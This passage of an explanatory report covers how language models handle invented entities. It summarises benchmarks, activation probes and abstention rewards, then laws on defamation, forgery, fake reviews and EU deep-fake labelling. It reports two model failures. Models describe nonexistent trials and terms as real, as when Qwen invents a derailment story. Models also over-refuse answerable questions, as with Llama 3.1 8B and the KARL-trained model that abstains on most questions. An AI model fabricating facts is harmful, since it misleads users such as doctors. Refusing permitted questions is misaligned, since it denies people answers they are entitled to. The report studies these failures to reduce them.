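Authors can also run the check before they submit a paper, as Sakai and colleagues recommend. A false alarm then takes them only a few minutes to resolve, and they are the people most likely to know where the source came from. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, put the cost of scanning one conference's papers with RefChecker at about four cents per paper. Their method searches the web again for any reference that the databases don't confirm, and it ignores minor errors such as a wrong year. Many authors don't check carefully. *Detecting and Correcting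 Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify references from AI tools, but 42% said they paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

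## Training and testing models to recognise invented things

Authors who paste in a chatbot's references without checking them rely on the chatbot not to invent any. They may also rely on it to detect inventions that come from someone else. Suppose the doctor who heard about the Harlow trial asks a language model, "What did the 2019 Harlow trial find?" The model should answer that there was no such trial, or at least that it has no information about one. If she asks instead for a published trial of the drug, her question contains no invention to detect, and the model only has to avoid inventing a trial. A model could succeed at one task and fail at the other. A chatbot that cited only famous papers would rarely invent a reference, but it might still describe the Harlow trial to anyone who mentioned it.

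In both cases the model can abstain, meaning it declines to answer, says it doesn't know, or says the thing may not exist.

### Questions about 62,411 invented things

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested how well models notice that a question names something invented. To make the invented names sound real, they built them from real ones. For technical terms, they replaced half the words of a real term with words from other terms, or with blends of two words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, which they call entities, they joined a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase from the same category. This produced names such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

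They then searched Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents containing more than 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for every candidate name and removed the 28% that appeared there at least once. After they also thinned out overused patterns, 62,411 names remained, made up of 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

Dolma is not a complete record of what exists, though this method treats it as one. As a check, Jung and Gonen had a model with Google search look for 2,260 of the names. It flagged 4.6% as existing, and excluding those names hardly changed the results.

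The questions covered whether the thing exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model gave information about the thing as though it were real. Jung and Gonen tested six widely used open-weight models on the whole set. On average, the models failed to abstain on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of the questions about meaning. Gemma 3 did far worse than the others, but without it the averages would still differ, at about 10% and 23%.

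The wording matters because "What does entermolecule chemistry mean?" presupposes that it exists, while "Does entermolecule chemistry exist?" does not. Newer models showed the same weakness on a sample of 1,060 invented terms.

| Share of answers that treated an invented term as real | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it begin? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
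| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always responds with doubt when someone asks directly whether an invented term exists, yet it explains what such terms mean about four times in ten. It also did worse than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash on three of the four questions.

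The hallucination rates for questions about meaning are probably too high. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a sensible person could explain what the phrase would mean without claiming that doctors use it. The judge, another language model, accepted answers with enough caveats but counted a plain explanation as a hallucination. Questions about dates are a fairer test, because nobody can work out a year from the words. Gemini 3.6 Flash still supplied one, or otherwise went along with the question, 14.1% of the time.

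Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that counted as abstaining and found that 17% still contained false statements about something related. When asked about the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name. It then made up a story about a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had briefly grounded a Delta plane.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

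Larger models know more, but they are sometimes worse at recognising that something doesn't exist. In the Qwen 3 family, the smallest version, with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), explained 31.0% of invented entities as if they were real. The rate fell to 9.9% for the version with 14 billion parameters, but was 23.5% for the one with 32 billion. Among Llama models, the rate for invented terms rose from 26.4% with 8 billion parameters to 50.9% with 70 billion. Jung and Gonen don't establish why. One possibility is that a larger model has more related knowledge from which to assemble a convincing answer.

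Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did well when asked whether a term existed and badly otherwise. DeepSeek-R1 32B accepted 9.4% of invented terms when asked about existence and 67.0% when asked about meaning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B accepted 54.8% of terms in the meaning questions when set to reason briefly and 41.0% when set to reason for longer. This suggests that longer reasoning helps, but at the longer setting the model often reached its output limit before answering. Jung and Gonen could therefore count only the questions it finished, which may have been the easier ones.

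Specialist training gave mixed results. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, accepted 47.2% of invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general model. BioMistral did worse than its own base model (76.0% against 66.8%). SaulLM, a legal model tested on invented legal terms, also did worse than the general model it was built from (89.7% against 63.8%), so a lawyer using it would have been more likely to get a definition of a doctrine that doesn't exist.

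The only proprietary models in the study were Google's, so it doesn't show how the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic would do. Jung and Gonen also remark that the current chat versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before they answer, which often helps them to abstain, probably because the search finds nothing. They give three reasons why the problem remains. A search for a rare term may return a few pages that the model handles badly. Searches in languages other than English may find too little, so that the model doubts real things. And hospitals or security agencies may not allow a model to search. Search also fails when an invented thing has already been written about, as bixonimania had.

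### Names assembled from real ones

An older benchmark, *HalluLens*, gives some idea of which inventions are most convincing. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made one set of names by swapping words between those of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing names such as "Penapis lusitanica", which sounds like a species but isn't one. For another set, they had language models make up businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and used web searches to confirm that these didn't exist. They then asked 13 models to describe each invention.

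All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the made-up businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the recombined names and 18.7% of the others. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using real parts in the names, because the subjects differ too, and models may be less accurate about bacteria than about bookshops.

Bang and colleagues also measured how often the models refused to answer questions about real things, using Wikipedia facts that were almost certainly in the models' training data.

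| | Accepted recombined names | Accepted made-up businesses, events and products | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B does well in the earlier columns, but the last column shows that it refuses five out of six questions that have an answer. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any test that asked only about invented things. Jung and Gonen found a milder version of the same pattern, in which the three small models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

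How cautious a model is also depends on how people use it. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), models answered questions from supplied documents and could choose a refusal code if something was wrong. Some questions had a false premise, such as a company's nonexistent "Mars division". GPT-4o, which hardly ever refused in HalluLens, wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions here, but failed to refuse only 4.3% of those it should have refused.

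### One invented detail among real ones

All of these tests use direct questions about the invented thing, but in practice it may be one detail in a long message about something else. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. After physicians checked the cases, the researchers counted how often several models elaborated on the false detail.

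Medical Economics (2025) reports that, without safeguards, models accepted an invented medical detail in up to 83% of cases. A prompt urging caution lowered the rate but didn't eliminate errors. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a researcher says that "a single misleading phrase can prompt a confident yet entirely wrong answer". The real details around an invented one may make it harder to notice, as in a mostly sound reference list.

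A single hallucination rate can hide large differences in harm. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They sorted the errors by severity, for much the same reason that Hosseini objected to counting all fabricated references alike.

### Signals inside the model

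Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers suggest that a model can have the information it needs to doubt a term and still explain it. Researchers can look for that information in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it calculates as it processes text. A "feature" is a direction in this space of numbers that corresponds to something recognisable.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier projects, by Ferrando and colleagues and by Anthropic, that found features indicating whether a model knows a given person or thing. These features influence whether the model answers or abstains.

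Anthropic's 2025 work suggests how. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, describe the mechanism it found roughly as follows:

1. By default, a circuit in the model leads it to decline to answer.
2. When the question names something familiar, the known-entity features become active and suppress that circuit, so the model answers.
3. When the name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the circuit and the model declines.
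4. Sometimes the features suppress the circuit when they shouldn't, and the model hallucinates.

Anthropic's researchers tested this by intervening on the features, and produced both refusals and hallucinations. The mechanism would help explain why recombined names are so effective. "Penapis lusitanica" has the form of thousands of real species names, which may be enough to make it seem familiar. Familiarity with a name is also a poor guide to how much a model knows about it. A model might recognise a real scholar's name, no longer decline to answer, and then have to guess the title of one of the scholar's papers.

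Itai and colleagues looked for a single direction that controls abstention. They took real questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and replaced the real name with a fictional one, such as *Starlight Reverie*. From 64 such pairs they calculated the average activation for each type of question and subtracted one from the other:

r = (average activation, fictional names) − (average activation, real names)

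The questions in each pair differ only in the name, so r should mostly reflect the difference between real and fictional names. The researchers then added or subtracted a multiple of r from the model's activations while it answered new questions. In the middle layers, adding it made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. Random directions of the same kind had no effect.

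Adding r also made the model abstain more on questions about real things, so the direction affects caution in general. The researchers found similar directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests, and these overlapped a little with r. In one example, they subtracted the direction for harmful requests and asked who plays "Susie Trenton" in the film *When We First Met*. The model had previously failed to recall any such character, but now it named a fictional actress. If this happens more widely, making a model less likely to refuse harmless requests could also make it more likely to describe things that don't exist. The study tested only two small models, with three and four billion parameters, on questions built in the same way as the 64 pairs.

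### Flagging inventions as the model writes them

Activations may also reveal when a model is inventing something itself. Obeso and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to flag invented names, dates and citations as soon as the model writes them. They did it in four steps:

1. They had models write long answers full of specific details to thousands of prompts about medicine, law, history and other subjects. Some prompts asked for references.
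2. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet picked out each entity in the answers, searched the web for it, and labelled it as supported or not.
3. For each token, the simplest probe calculated p = σ(w·h + b). Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a range from 0 to 1. Training adjusted w and b until p was high for unsupported entities and low for supported ones.
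4. The highest p among an entity's tokens became the score for that entity.

The probe runs alongside the model and needs no search, so it adds almost no computation. On Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe gave an invented entity a higher score than a real one 87% of the time. A version that also made small changes to the model reached 90%. The best-known alternative, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 71%.

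The probes are less useful in practice than these figures suggest. If the better probe is set to wrongly flag 10% of real entities, it catches about 72% of invented ones. In an answer with 100 entities, ten of them invented, it would flag about seven invented entities and nine real ones. The labels were also imperfect. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method caught 81% of the errors but rejected 16% of the details left unchanged.

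Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know" whenever a score passed a set level. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They reasonably call this impractical for real use.

A probe trained on one model can detect inventions in another model's text almost as well as in the first model's. A publisher could in theory run one over a submitted manuscript to choose, with little effort, which references to look up first. But the probes target invented entities, so they may miss errors in how real ones are related, such as a real article cited for something it doesn't show.

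### Making it pay to abstain

To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and announcing the penalty in advance. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold the test's designer chooses.

If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

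This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If it is only 60% sure, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and it should abstain.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1 point) | t = 0.75 (lose 3 points) |
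|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |

No description of the Harlow trial's results can be right, so a model scores better by abstaining if wrong answers carry any penalty. But whether it abstains depends on its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, so the penalty only helps if that estimate is reasonably accurate.

Developers can use the same scores in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. For each question, the model produced several answers, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. If abstentions and wrong answers earn the same reward, a group containing only those two has nothing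 above average, and the model learns nothing from it. With the three-way reward, the abstentions in such a group score above average, so the training favours them.

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, so the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of being right. If abstaining earns a, answering has the higher expected reward only when p is above (1 + a)/2. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered a set of factual questions with the help of retrieved documents.

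| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

A model trained only to be right almost stops abstaining. Training with a reward of 0 for abstaining halves the number of wrong answers and lowers accuracy by less than four points, which is a very good trade-off. Raising the reward to 0.5 removes another 3.6 points of wrong answers, but also 6.1 points of right ones. This roughly matches the theory, since the answers given up at this stage should have a 50% to 75% chance of being right.

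The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues conclude that it is 0, but they score the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, so each wrong answer loses one point. If each one lost three points, as might suit medicine, the model trained with 0.5 would score 3.1 points per 100 questions and the model trained with 0 would score −1.6.

Other methods give similar results. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model according to whether retrieved documents support its answers. It reports that after this training, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions. Accuracy fell by less than 15% relative to its level before training, because the model mostly abstained where it would otherwise have been wrong.

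### The abstention trap

The three-way reward can also make a model abstain far too often. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in *KARL* to train Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that people had typed into Google. The trained model abstained on 83.0% of them, and its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

Gao and colleagues trace this to the early stages of training. A weak model gets many questions wrong every time, so most of the groups that provide any training signal about abstaining contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining earns more than the average reward in these groups, so the model learns to abstain on every question before it learns which ones it could have answered. Once it always abstains, every response in a group earns the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. They call this the abstention trap. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward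 Gradient* (2026) derives the same kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

A large drop in accuracy isn't inevitable. When Wei and colleagues trained the same model on different questions, its accuracy on the same benchmark fell only from 27.7% to 23.5%.

To avoid the trap, Gao and colleagues make the reward depend on what the model can answer. If at least one in the model's group of answers to a question is right, they treat the question as one it can answer and penalise abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns the full reward. Early in training, they also reward only right answers on some questions, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain.

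| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Their method produces more correct answers than the three-way reward, but also more wrong ones. If one point is deducted for each wrong answer, it scores 26.0 points per 100 questions, compared with 23.4 for the three-way reward. If three points are deducted, it scores −7.4, compared with 0.4. With either method, the model also loses many of the correct answers it can learn to give when it must always attempt an answer.

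Small models can be very sensitive to the exact reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested several rewards for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3% and abstained on 41.0% of questions. With the same reward, Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question. On open-ended questions, the training failed because the model said "I don't know" so rarely at the start that there were almost no abstentions to reward.

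Another approach is to train the model to give a confidence level with each answer. Damani and colleagues reward right answers but also penalise the model by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence is penalised 0.81, and one given with 20% confidence only 0.04. A hospital could then ignore answers below 75% confidence and a quiz player could accept any above 30%, without retraining the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* proposes a similar fix.

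### Why plausible inventions are the hardest to flag

Most of this training uses real questions with real answers, so it teaches models to abstain when they lack the information to answer. It may also help with invented things, depending on whether a model treats them like real things it has little information about.

Jung and Gonen's results suggest that models respond to invented names much as they do to rare real ones. They compared invented names with rare real names, which appear no more than 15 times in the Dolma corpus, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. They measured how often eight models abstained across four types of question and two sets of names. The abstention rates for invented and rare names had a correlation of 0.777, compared with 0.306 for invented and common names. The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare names, for example by admitting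 uncertainty or suggesting a misspelling.

A correlation doesn't mean that the rates were equal, and part of it must come from some models being more cautious about everything. But general caution would also raise the correlation with common things, which was much lower.

The similarity makes sense, because a model has little besides a name's form to judge it by, whether the name appeared five times in its training data or never. The more closely that form matches real names, the less there is to mark the name as invented. Models hallucinated more about invented names that a language model rated as more likely text, those whose words followed each other more smoothly, and those that most resembled the real name they came from. These correlations were weak, at about 0.2, so plausibility explains only a little of why models accept one invented name and reject another.

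People have much the same difficulty. Two fluent English speakers rated how well-formed a sample of the terms seemed, from 1 to 5. The invented terms averaged 3.89 and the rare real ones 3.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. The raters hardly agreed with each other, which also suggests that how a term looks is a poor guide to whether it is real.

A model that can't tell an invented trial from an obscure one can still give a good answer if it words it carefully. "I don't know of a 2019 Harlow trial" is true in either case. If the model instead says "There was no Harlow trial" and the trial is real, the doctor could ignore sound evidence or accuse an honest colleague of making it up. The first answer also gives her a reason to search a register of trials, which can settle the question better than the model's memory can.

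## Where laws, platforms and AI developers draw the line

A language model's output can leave open whether the Harlow trial took place, but a court or regulator has to decide whether the person who made it up broke a rule. Some rules apply only when an invention involves a real person, while others also cover entirely invented people and things.

### Rules that need a real person

Defamation law protects reputations, so a claimant has to show that readers would take the damaging statement to be about them. If a newspaper accuses Carol Whitford of poisoning her husband, nobody can sue on her behalf. Ellen Marsh may not have a claim over the dehumidifier review either, since praising a quiet machine doesn't damage her reputation.

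A writer who invents a person can still defame a real one by accident. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle*, an English newspaper, ran a humorous piece about a churchwarden from Peckham called Artemus Jones, whom it placed in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said it had made him up, but a barrister called Artemus Jones sued, and his friends testified that they had thought the article was about him. He won £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award in *Hulton v Jones* (1910). The newspaper's intent was no defence. The test was whether sensible readers would think the story was about a real man, so defamation law can depend on what an audience believes even though it requires a real target.

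American law has a similar requirement for aggravated identity theft, which adds two years in prison for someone who, while committing certain other crimes, knowingly uses "a means of identification of another person". In 2000 Ignacio Flores-Figueroa, a Mexican citizen working illegally, gave his employer a false name and identity numbers that belonged to nobody. In 2006 he gave the employer new forged cards with his real name and numbers that belonged to other people. The Supreme Court held in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) that prosecutors had to prove he knew the numbers were other people's.

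For synthetic identities, the ruling means that the extra two years can depend on where the fraudster got the number. Suppose he picks Carol's Social Security number at random and it belongs to a real child. He isn't guilty of the aggravated offence unless he knew that the number belonged to a real person, although the child suffers just as much. If he bought it from a thief who specialises in children's numbers, prosecutors have a much stronger case.

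If none of Carol's details belong to a real person, the offence can't apply, and prosecutors lose its guaranteed two-year sentence. They can still charge the fraudster with bank fraud or with making false statements to a bank, each of which carries up to 30 years in prison. The ring that used 7,000 synthetic identities faced bank fraud charges. It is also a crime to falsely present a number as one's own Social Security number, or to make identity documents that only appear to come from a government. All of these charges treat the lender or the government as the one deceived, and prosecutors don't have to prove that Carol was ever a real person.

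### Rules that cover the wholly invented

Under English law, a document is false if it purports to have been made by "an existing person" who "did not in fact exist" (Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, section 9(1)(h)). A tenant who writes himself a reference from an invented former landlord has therefore made a false document. He is guilty of forgery if he also intends somebody to accept it as genuine and, as a result, to act to their own or someone else's disadvantage. The crime is complete once he has made the document with that intent, even if nobody reads it.

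Judges have kept this provision narrow. In *R v More* (1987), a man opened a building society account in the name of Jessel, paid in a cheque meant for a real M. R. Jessel, and later signed a withdrawal form as Jessel. The House of Lords held that the form was not a forgery, because it purported to come from the person who had opened the account and really did come from him. By the same reasoning, a fraudster who has always dealt with a bank as Carol Whitford might not be committing forgery by signing that name, though he could still be guilty of fraud.

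The American rule on reviews, which bars businesses from presenting invented reviewers as real, also applies when the fake targets no real person. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could already act against deceptive reviews, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision had taken away one of its main ways of recovering consumers' money. The FTC argued that dishonest businesses had little to fear because it also lacked an efficient way to seek fines.

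Under the text attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a business that buys a fake review breaks the rule only if it knew or should have known that the review was fake, but this condition doesn't apply to a business that writes one. A shop may therefore break the rule without meaning to deceive anyone if a careless employee publishes a language model's invented review of the shop's own product, although the agency would have to show some knowledge before it could collect a fine. Websites that merely host customers' reviews are exempt.

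The same rule covers fake followers and likes. Its definition lists both accounts "not associated with a real individual" and accounts set up with a real person's details without their consent. The rule therefore treats Carol's account and a false account in Ellen's name the same way.

New York goes further in one respect, with a law that applies only to performers who don't exist. Since June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement has had to disclose any synthetic performer they know is in it. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. An AI-generated Carol who demonstrates the dehumidifier on video needs a disclosure. A replica of Ellen falls outside this law, but other New York laws protect her face and voice. The law exempts audio-only advertisements, and advertisements for films and games if they use the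 performer as the film or game does. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that, which is small for a national advertiser.

### The European Commission's four criteria

The fullest official statement of the plausibility test is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). They interpret Article 50 of the AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake to disclose that it is artificial. Private, non-professional use is exempt. The guidelines split the Act's definition of a deep fake into four criteria, all of which the content must meet:

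1. **Resemblance.** The content must be highly similar to the subject it simulates, though not identical.
2. **Existing.** The subject must exist, or be something that plausibly could exist or could have existed.
3. **Persons, objects, places, entities or events.** The Commission reads these words broadly. Persons include realistic avatars, entities are animals and other living things, and events are realistic scenes.
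4. **False appearance.** The content would falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from and how someone made it, while truthfulness concerns whether the facts in it are correct.

An AI-generated video of Carol praising the dehumidifier would meet all four, even if everything she said about the machine were true, because viewers would think a real customer had filmed herself. A test that treats authenticity separately from truthfulness can therefore cover an accurate review by an invented reviewer.

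Some content falls outside the definition because nobody would believe it. The Commission's examples include an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese in human language, and a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which isn't credible even though the tower is real. An impossible subject is still covered if it could mislead people, so a convincing video of bees powering a computer might need a label.

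Content can be a deep fake whatever its maker intended. A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results is another example, even if the executive approved every word and the results are accurate, because employees would still think they were watching the executive speak. The law firm Reed Smith points out that consent has no bearing on whether something is a deep fake, and that a label doesn't imply that the content is harmful or unlawful.

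The maker must consider who will see the content. A video for a subscriber-only page or a company newsletter should be assessed for that audience, not for the whole internet. Reed Smith warns that a video designed to be shared has a much wider foreseeable audience. The American reviews rule applies a more limited version of this idea to the disclosures it requires. Ordinary consumers must be able to understand them, and if an advertisement targets children or elderly people, those groups count as ordinary consumers.

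### A lighter duty for fiction

Fiction gets different treatment depending on whether the audience would mistake part of it for reality.

| Content | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Fictitious castle in a video game | Not a deep fake |
| Real actor in front of an AI-generated prairie | Not a deep fake |
| Film with a digital replica of a dead actor | Deep fake, lighter disclosure |
| Teleshopping-style video in which simulated customers use a product | Deep fake, ordinary disclosure |

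The lighter disclosure must still tell the audience that the content is artificial, but it need not spoil the work. Reed Smith suggests that a notice at the start or in the closing credits may be enough, rather than a label on screen throughout.

Content qualifies only if it is *evidently* artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. The ordinary duty applies if the content's nature is ambiguous, or if it is partly creative and partly informative. A documentary that shows an invented event therefore still needs a clear label, however artistic the filming. An advertisement could qualify, but Reed Smith thinks this is unlikely in practice.

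### Can "existing" mean "could exist"?

The AI Act's definition of a deep fake refers to "existing" persons and things, and Carol is invented. But the European Commission (2026) interpreted the word broadly in its May draft, to include any subject that "can exist or could have existed". Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, explained that a realistic picture of a fictitious person would then count as a deep fake.

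In June, eight European broadcasting and advertising sales associations argued in egta's *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission had departed from the text of the Act by equating "existing" with "realistic". They also objected that the Commission judged content by the most easily misled viewer instead of an average one.

The wording gives them a good case. If "existing" only means realistic, the second criterion adds very little to the fourth, because content about something nobody could believe in would hardly appear authentic. The first criterion causes another difficulty, because the guidelines call for the maker to compare the content with its subject, including the subject's distinctive features. The maker can easily do this for a video of a politician, but not for the video of Carol, who does not exist.

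The Commission bases its reply on the purpose of the rule, which is to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. It calls plausible but invented content "a major source of deception". The word "events" also gives its reading some support, because people usually fake events that never happened. If the rule covered only real events, an AI-generated video of a bomb going off in an unidentifiable shopping street might need no label, even though it could well cause panic.

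The broadcasters' request is also closer to the Commission's position than their argument about the wording is. They asked the Commission to limit the definition of deep fakes to content with "an actual risk of deception". An invented customer in a realistic advertisement carries that risk, so Carol would still fall within the definition. EASA's reading would exclude her because it requires a particular person or thing to be identifiable.

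Much of the opposition was about too many labels. "If warning messages become ubiquitous, people will stop noticing them," said Sophia Wistehube, a lawyer at the European Broadcasting Union, in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026). Retailers had a similar worry, and EuroCommerce (2026) gave the example of a shop that generates an image of a living room to show off a sofa. The think tank Interface pointed out a different problem in its *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), which is that a label tells viewers that AI made the content but not whether the content is accurate, so a harmless picture gets the same label as a dangerous one.

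The Commission kept its reading of "existing" but changed several other things.

| | Draft, May 2026 | Guidelines, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects that needn't be real | Anything that can exist or could have existed | Anything that plausibly can exist or could have existed |
| Subjects that defy nature | Excluded | Excluded if they also have no potential to mislead |
| Audience | Anyone who may be exposed to the content | The reasonably foreseeable audience |
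| Setting | No general guidance | Assessors weigh the setting and what viewers expect |
| Product advertisements | Minor edits, such as colour correction, probably have little effect | An AI background is acceptable if the advertisement doesn't mislead about the product |

These changes address many of the practical complaints. The sofa can be shown in an invented living room, as long as the picture doesn't make the sofa itself look better than it is. But Reed Smith reports that the technology industry didn't get the narrower concept of a deep fake it had hoped for.

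The objectors have the stronger argument about the wording, but the EU's Court of Justice gives considerable weight to purpose when it interprets legislation, and purpose favours the Commission. The Commission's reading may well survive, though a company facing a large fine could reasonably argue that its invented model resembled nobody who exists.

### The guidelines' formal status

The guidelines advise national authorities and companies but aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

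It is less clear when the guidelines formally took effect. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved only the content of the text on 20 July because the translations weren't ready. The guidelines would apply only once the Commission formally adopted them, which it would do when all the language versions were available. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted. When last updated on 5 November, the page offered them in every official EU language except Romanian, 23 in all. Its only publication date is 20 July, so formal adoption may or may not have followed. Either way, the duty to label deep fakes has applied since August because it comes from the Act itself.

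### Why an invented citation falls outside

Only images, audio and video can be deep fakes, so a written reference to the Harlow trial would not count as one even if it deceived every doctor who read it. Carol's written review would not count either, but her video would need a label.

Under a separate rule for text, anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Under the guidelines, these matters include health and scientific developments, so an AI-written article about the drug might need a label. Ordinary product descriptions don't need one unless they make claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. The rule doesn't apply when a chatbot tells a patient about bixonimania, because an answer to one person isn't published.

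A publisher can also avoid the label if a competent person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines give academic peer review as an example of human review, although peer reviewers have let many invented references through. But the Commission requires fact-checking at a minimum and doesn't accept a superficial look, so a journal whose reviewers checked none of the references might have trouble claiming the exemption if challenged.

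The exemption probably matters less than it seems. The label would tell the doctor that AI had written the article, but she would still have to search for the Harlow trial to find out whether it was real. A human author who invents a trial without AI has nothing to disclose under Article 50.

Since 2022, EU consumer law has banned traders from submitting false consumer reviews, or commissioning others to submit them, to promote products. The ban covers text, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

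### YouTube and India

YouTube has had a similar rule to the Commission's since 2024. Creators must disclose altered or synthetic content that viewers could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. The rule covers realistic scenes that never happened, such as a tornado moving towards a town, but not someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. If creators repeatedly fail to disclose such content, YouTube can remove their videos or suspend the creators from its revenue-sharing programme.

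Creators don't need to disclose that AI helped them write a script. If a presenter reads an AI-invented citation to camera, the disclosure rule doesn't cover the citation, because the presenter and the room are real.

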